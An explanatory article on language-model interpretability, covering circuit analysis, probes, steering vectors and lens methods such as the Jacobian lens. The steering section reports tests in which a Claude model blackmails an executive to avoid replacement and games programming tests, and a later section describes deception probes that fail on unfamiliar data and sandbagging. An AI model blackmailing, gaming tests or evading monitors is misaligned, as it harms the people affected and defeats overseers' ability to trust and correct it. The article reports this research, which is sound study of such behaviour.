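*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied circuit analysis to GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model trained on ordinary text. The paper studied prompts like the clean one above, in which the model has to continue with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

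They traced the computation backwards from the output by path patching, a variant of patching in which the new activation reaches only chosen later parts. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. They began with heads that affect the scores directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. Of the model's 144 heads, 26 made up the circuit, in seven classes, two of which share a row here:

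| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy "John" to the position after its first appearance |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 7 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Pass this signal to the last position, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Place weight on the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
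| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they place weight on |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Unexpectedly, the induction heads helped to mark where "John" had appeared instead of predicting the next token. This position affected the name movers more than the name itself did. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they limit the loss when the model is wrong.

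The researchers then tested the whole circuit, C, by replacing every other head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. Let M be the full model and F the average logit difference.

**Faithfulness** requires C to perform like M. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the model M to behave alike when both lose the same heads. If a model ran two identical circuits in parallel, either one alone would be faithful but incomplete, because the model would still work after losing that circuit's heads, while the circuit would not. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should therefore be small. This gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, in a search for the worst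 cases.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit C to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal reveals that head's contribution. With those other heads removed, each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The circuit thus passed two tests and failed the hardest version of the third. The faithfulness score is also less impressive than it seems, since a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. The researchers also left the MLPs in place throughout these tests. The model usually still worked when they removed any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of them, so the 26 heads are only part of the explanation.

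Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause mistakes. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although the researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of the example without the circuit.

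### A first attempt at 70 billion parameters

GPT-2 small was much weaker than the strongest models even in 2022. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger, with 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. They looked only at how it gets from the answer to its letter, not at how it works out which answer is true. A 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while the large one did so 68% of the time.

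Using direct logit attribution, the researchers identified 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) that supplied 80% of the direct positive contributions to the right letter's logit. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer's letter. Some of these components were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. Other heads bring information from the text of the right answer to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

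The methods still located the relevant parts, at least near the output, but were less successful in explaining what information those parts use. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads into three dimensions without loss of performance, and suspected that these dimensions represent "the nth item in a list". If so, they should work for any labels. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The dimensions apparently mix general information about position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D.

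Individual patches also gave confusing results. The two parts with the largest direct effects on the output had much smaller overall effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation.

### Models trained with most weights at zero

OpenAI researchers later tried to make the circuits simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

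The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons, attention channels and residual stream entries that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token, with everything else fixed at its average. They measured circuit size as the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining units, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

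The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early MLP produces one signal that a string has opened and another for the kind of mark. A later head uses the first to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. That average shrinks as the text grows, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make errors on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about inputs outside the original task is stronger evidence for an explanation than any score on the original prompts. But the researchers chose the three circuits they studied because they looked simple, and one of these, which tracks the type of a variable, was only partly interpretable.

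For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model.

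They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Other researchers try to split a dense model's weights directly into simple components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

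### Backups, ablations and narrow prompts

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Lieberum and colleagues suspected similar behaviour in Chinchilla. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, named this the Hydra effect and found that the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 3.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.9.

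Path patching avoids part of this problem. When it measures a head's direct effect on the output, the other heads keep their original values and cannot compensate. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way. Testing whether restoring a part's clean activation is enough to recover the behavior also helps to find redundant parts. But listing everything the model could use requires searching through combinations of removals, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part.

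Results also depend on what replaces the original activation. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: replacing a name or subject with a similar one, and adding random noise to its embedding. Experiments with noise had suggested that the MLPs around layer 16 were especially important to GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, but the peak effect there was two to five times lower with replaced words. In the indirect-object task, the two methods picked out different heads, and neither found more than one of the three name movers when heads were patched one at a time. With noise, one duplicate-token head seemed to harm the answer. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters on real text, and they recommend replacing words and measuring logit differences. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also favors measuring logit differences over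 counting how many predictions a patch flips.

A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the parts that are irrelevant according to an explanation with their values on randomly chosen texts, and swaps any two values that should be equivalent. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits do not fully pass it. They still prefer replacing values with averages to patching between paired prompts, because incomplete circuits scored well under patching. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the parts that copy the name.

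The narrow range of prompts is harder to fix. Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates, and their account does not fully explain the model's behaviour once a sentence repeats both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is only about 80% accurate on indirect objects, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' work. The gap may come partly from different scoring, since Wang and colleagues counted only whether the model rated "Mary" more probable than "John", and it gave "Mary" an average probability of just 49%.

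Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to use narrow sets of prompts to find a circuit's parts, but to confirm the circuit on a wide set that varies everything the explanation mentions. The Chinchilla study ran this kind of test with random letters, and its explanation held only partly. Attribution graphs, which researchers later used on production models, explain one prompt at a time. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, checked the units of their quotation-mark circuit on all kinds of code from the training data and found that only some kept the same meaning throughout.

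## Directions found from labelled examples, with probes and steering

In circuit analysis, researchers start from a model's parts and work out what each one does. They can also start from a property they care about, such as whether a statement is true, and look for the direction that represents it. For this they need texts with and without the property.

### Two ways to find a direction

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property turns an activation h into a probability:

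p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher adjusts only the vector w and the number b, until the probabilities fit the labels. For more than two classes the probe becomes softmax(Ah + b), with one row of the matrix A per class. Training takes little computation, and probes are a common baseline for sparse autoencoders.

A difference-of-means direction needs no training at all:

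v = (average h over texts with the property) − (average h over texts without it)

The two methods can give different directions. In the earlier example, a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). If texts about cats are happy as often as other texts are, the difference of means is the "cat" direction, (1, 0). A trained probe would learn a multiple of (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the "happy" direction and so unaffected by it. The difference of means is therefore the more natural choice for adding a property to an activation, and the trained probe for detecting it.

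Now suppose that 80% of the cat texts are happy and 20% of the others are. The difference of means becomes (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48), which is partly a direction for happiness. This direction may still work well on texts with the same imbalance, so testing it on them would not reveal the problem.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe with enough capacity can also learn a task with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy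 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on parts of speech, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy on parts of speech. Barez and colleagues note that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe has found the property or exploited something else.

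Control tasks deal with the capacity of the probe, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information.

### The Othello board

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of the board game Othello, all made up of random legal moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must enclose some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model received only lists of squares, such as A4, and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

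The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20%, only slightly lower than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

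In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the colours. The colour probes did worse because a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. A direction that separates "mine" from "yours" gives the right colour on only half of the turns, and a linear probe cannot flip its answer on the others. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

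Both groups also edited the model's representation of the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe gave a different state for one disc. They then compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the "mine" or "yours" direction for the disc's square to the residual stream at every layer, which gave 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased the disc and gave 0.02 errors.

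This is strong evidence that the model computes its moves from its representation of the board, especially since the edits also worked for boards that could never have appeared in training. Late in the game, however, the model often represented the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may also use shortcuts that don't depend on every disc.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that two Othello models had linear representations of the board. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer used its representation to choose moves, but a one-layer model did not. With probes alone, the two models would have looked much the same.

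### Steering Claude with emotion vectors

Adding a direction to the residual stream in this way is called steering:

h′ = h + αv

The researcher chooses the vector v, the strength α, and the layers and tokens at which to add the vector. A negative α pushes the model away from the property. The single refusal direction mentioned earlier largely controls whether chat models refuse requests.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed steering study of a large production model. The team, at Anthropic, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion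 is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions. To remove signals unrelated to emotion, they also took out the main directions of variation in a set of neutral texts.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activations changed with the dose, although the prompts were otherwise nearly identical.

To test whether the vectors influence preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned the choices into scores on the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector on the tokens that named an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would then choose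 it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Each added vector was half as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer (a strength of 0.5).

Much weaker steering changed the model's behaviour in two tests of misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The other measures how often the model games the tests (reward hacking) in seven programming tasks where no honest solution can pass them.

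| Test | "Desperate" subtracted | "Desperate" added | "Calm" subtracted | "Calm" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, strength 0.05 (22% without steering) | 0% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Reward hacking, strength 0.1 | about 5% | about 70% | about 65% | about 10% |

In one programming example, steering the model towards desperation made it game the tests. Its writing showed no sign of desperation, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the cause.

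Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative. With "angry", the blackmail rate peaked at a low steering strength, and at higher strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to give in to users' mistaken opinions, and subtracting them made it harsher.

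These experiments show that steering with the vectors can change behaviour, but it is less clear whether the same representations drive blackmail without steering. The "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail. This is consistent with such a role, but it is only a correlation across six prompts. The blackmail tests also used an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final one identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues say that other mechanisms surely contribute, and that the results do not imply that the model feels anything.

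They also found that an emotion can have more than one direction. The vector for an emotion in the current speaker is nearly perpendicular to the vector for the same emotion in the other participant.

### Circles and curves

Some features don't fit the description used so far, in which a feature has a strength along a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in the same way.

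Any two directions span a plane, so the researchers needed a test to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of separate features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, as might be the case for latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as might be the case for dog breeds. A circle is irreducible because, for any choice of axes, knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

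They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, they replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activation, so the models get the starting day from the circle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, rather than by moving around the circle of months, as the small transformer trained on modular addition might suggest. Asked what month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying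 from the question about August into a sum made it output 14. Only 28 neurons in one layer do much of this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 for weekdays or 12 for months.

The weekday circle may not be continuous either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, as if the angle represented the time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B at 6.3 degrees or less, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states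 that happen to lie in a circle.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of line length is a better example of a continuous curve. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line so that it can predict where the line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in these averages, even though a linear probe, which reads a single direction, could explain 98.5% of the variance in the count. Removing the curve's subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's coordinates in that subspace with those of another count changed where the model broke the line.

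A curve has two advantages over a straight line for representing the count. Vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and still be far apart, whereas 150 counts on a straight line would need either vectors of vastly different lengths or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. If both are angles, their dot product is the cosine of the difference and peaks when they match, whereas the product of two numbers on a line keeps growing as either one grows. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that the dot product peaks when only a few characters remain. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained on line breaks, removing the count's subspace had no effect early in training and began to matter as the curve formed.

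What has to change in the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that every feature has one direction. Engels and colleagues replace the sum of directions with

h(x) = V_1·f_1(x) + V_2·f_2(x) + …

where f_i(x) is now a short list of numbers and the matrix V_i has one column for each of them. The residual stream is still a sum of contributions from features, and most features may still need only one column. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable exceptions and could not tell whether others are rare or just hard to find. The exceptions do matter for methods that look for single directions, since these break a curve into pieces. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten learned directions, each active over its own range of counts, together approximate the one curve.

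### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes usually do well on new examples from the data set they were trained on, but much worse on other data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early probes for truth failed on negated statements. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character has, even if the character hides it. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. In ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

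Most recent work on this problem concerns deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and worse than chance on other kinds. It describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. On one of the benchmark's seven data sets, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies.

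Part of the trouble may be that deception takes different forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Their best universal probe improved AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by up to 0.108. The larger gain relies on hindsight, so a monitor would achieve it only if its operators knew which type of deception to expect.

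The activations usually still contain the information when the data changes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. New probes trained on each data set still worked, so the information was still present, but its relation to the activations had changed, most of all for long answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that long inputs and conversations with many turns are difficult for probes, which is a problem for developers who want to use them as monitors in production.

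A change of model can affect a probe less than a change of text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from them. The probes still worked, but on one set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, because they had partly learned to detect how harmful a prompt sounds.

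A probe might transfer better if it used only the directions that keep their meaning. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B to a few principal components of the training activations. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well on three unfamiliar data sets as probes trained on those data sets. Finding the right components without the test data is harder. Having a language model choose them by reading the texts that activated each component most and least closed 78% of the gap on a data set about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

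## Lenses that read intermediate layers through the model's own output

Every language model has an unembedding, which maps vectors to words. A lens applies that map to vectors from earlier layers, with or without a correction, and gives a ranked list of words for any activation. Unlike a probe, which can find only a property that someone thought to label, a lens needs no labelled examples.

### Reading an early layer as if it were the last

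Because the residual stream is a sum, the final vector at a position is the vector h_l after layer l plus whatever the later layers add. The model's output is softmax(W_U norm(h_final)), where norm stands for the final layer normalisation. Leaving out the later additions gives the logit lens:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

This is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, shows these predictions from layer 15 up in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of these layers, the top tokens include generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

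The logit lens often produces gibberish in early layers because it assumes every layer represents a word along the same direction as the last layer. A layer can change that direction even though it only adds to the stream. For example, it can move a feature of strength 1 from direction a to direction b by adding b − a.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a correction for each layer:

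softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training the tuned lens adjusts only the matrix A_l and the vector b_l, leaving the model's weights fixed, so that the readout comes close to the model's final prediction. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

A lens that predicts the output well can fail to show the intermediate steps that lead to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tried the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". From 38% of the way through the layers, "red" was the top token and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the earliest layers, the learned matrix changed almost nothing, and the improvement over the logit lens came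 from the bias b_l, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a lens that measures cause and effect instead of fitting predictions. Suppose someone changes h_l at position t very slightly. The final vectors at that position and at later ones change too, and for a small enough change the response is proportional. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions: the entry in row i and column j gives the change in entry i of the final vector per unit of change in entry j of h_l. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of these matrices,

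J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this is the logit lens.

A made-up model with a two-dimensional stream and two tokens shows what the correction does. Let the unembedding read the score of "mind" from the first coordinate and the score of "bay" from the second. Let the layers after l turn every vector clockwise by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x). On some prompt, h_l is (0, 1). The later layers turn it into (1, 0), and the model predicts "mind". The logit lens reads (0, 1) directly and gives "bay". The Jacobian of this rotation is the same everywhere, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so

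J_l h_l = (0·0 + 1·1, −1·0 + 0·1) = (1, 0)

and the J-lens correctly gives "mind".

The Jacobians of real layers differ from prompt to prompt, unlike those of a fixed rotation. If the later layers rotated vectors a quarter turn clockwise on half the prompts and a quarter turn anticlockwise on the rest, the average Jacobian would be zero and the lens would show nothing. So the J-lens can read a direction only if later layers transform it similarly in many contexts.

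The averaging is meant to impose this restriction. For example, suppose a direction is active whenever the model has identified a spider. In a prompt about the number of legs, a small push along it might raise the score of "8" by 2 and that of "spider" by 1. In nine other prompts, about webs or venom, the same push might raise "spider" by 1 and leave "8" unchanged. The Jacobian from the prompt about legs would label the direction "8". Over all ten prompts, the average effect is 0.2 for "8" and 1 for "spider", so the averaged lens labels it "spider". The averaged lens therefore shows what the activation generally disposes the model to output, now or later, rather than what it makes the model output in the current prompt.

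Counting later positions also matters. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" is an unlikely token right after "Jordan" but a likely one later. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, notes that versions of the J-lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the study's tests.

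Nanda also explains why a Jacobian should reveal intermediate steps that a trained map skips. Suppose a later layer adds "red" whenever the strength of "Mars" exceeds 0.5, and that strength is always 0 or 1. "Mars" then predicts "red" perfectly, so a map trained to match the output turns "Mars" into "red". But a tiny increase from 0 or 1 doesn't cross the threshold and has no effect on "red", so the Jacobian at those points leaves "Mars" as "Mars".

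Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known but unspoken intermediate step. The J-lens ranked these steps highest on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. It beat the other two even when computed from only ten prompts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which it isn't built to do. On the Gemma prompt about webs, *J-Space* found "spiders" in the J-lens readout at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens gave "spider".

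### Five properties of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to test global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience. In this theory, most of the brain's specialised processes run in parallel and without awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many processes can read. People can report such information, call it to mind on purpose, reason with it and apply it to many tasks, while routine processing goes on without it. The researchers looked for these five properties mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

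The researchers first had to define the model's candidate workspace. Each token in the vocabulary has one J-lens vector, which gives more vectors than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of them can typically rebuild any activation in many ways. The researchers therefore allow only a few at a time, usually up to 25, with positive weights. They call the set of activations that such combinations can produce the J-space, and the closest match to a given activation is that activation's J-space component. They set the limit at 25 because, beyond about that number, adding another J-lens vector improved the match no more than adding a random direction in the median case.

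In most of the tests, the researchers measure how strongly two J-lens vectors are present in an activation, say 3 for "spider" and 0 for "ant", then swap the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

To study how the model reports its internal states, they asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer, and when they swapped it with "Rugby", the model named rugby. In another test, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model processed the question. The model named the word in most trials.

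These results alone would be weak evidence, since the lens selects directions by their effect on the output. Another direction for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, the researchers built concept vectors from differences between average activations, without using the lens, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. They then ran the swap with each part separately, on the naming task and on questions with an unstated intermediate step.

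| Swapped part | Naming task: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept's vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vectors' variance in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step questions. The rest of the vector had some effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed. Later layers apparently read the concept from the rest of the vector and write it into the J-space, where it influences the answer. This is the study's strongest evidence that the J-space does more than reflect an answer computed elsewhere.

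To test deliberate control, the researchers had the model copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. "Orange" was the top word in the readout over a range of layers, although nothing about fruit appeared in the output. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readout contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Such words almost never appeared without an instruction. Telling the model to ignore a concept also brought it into the readout, though less often than telling it to focus on the concept.

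The spider example tests reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, but replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changes the answer to 6. Across 50 similar questions, the swap changed the answer to match in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the "spider" vector contains some "8". In another prompt, Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order.

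The evidence for flexible use is weaker. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 when their strength was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number tokens.

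Selectivity means that some tasks should not depend on the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

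The researchers also revisited the task of breaking lines at a fixed width, for which earlier work had found a curve that represents the number of characters. While the model broke lines, the J-lens readout contained almost no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model thus uses the character count both to break lines and to report their length, but only the report depends on the J-space.

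### What the model can do with the J-space suppressed

Each swap changed one concept. To suppress the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens to avoid blocking the answer itself.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, and finding answers in a passage. On summaries, translation, analogies, trivia and sonnets, Sonnet 4.5 dropped well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written text held the intermediate results.

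Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) sums up the loss as one of "higher-order cognitive functions", but the researchers have no way to predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those a model can do without it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, so testing it would require a separate measure of automaticity.

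The same kind of intervention, over a smaller range of layers, also changed how the model wrote about experience. When the researchers asked it to narrate its stream of consciousness, it remained fluent but used more detached and mechanical language. Its language shifted the same way when it described the experience of an imagined person waiting for bad news, so the effect isn't specific to statements about itself.

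### Comparison with the workspace in the brain

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, discussed drafts of the study with the Anthropic team, and some of its experiments answer questions they raised. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), welcomes the study as a landmark but lists many differences between Claude and the brain.

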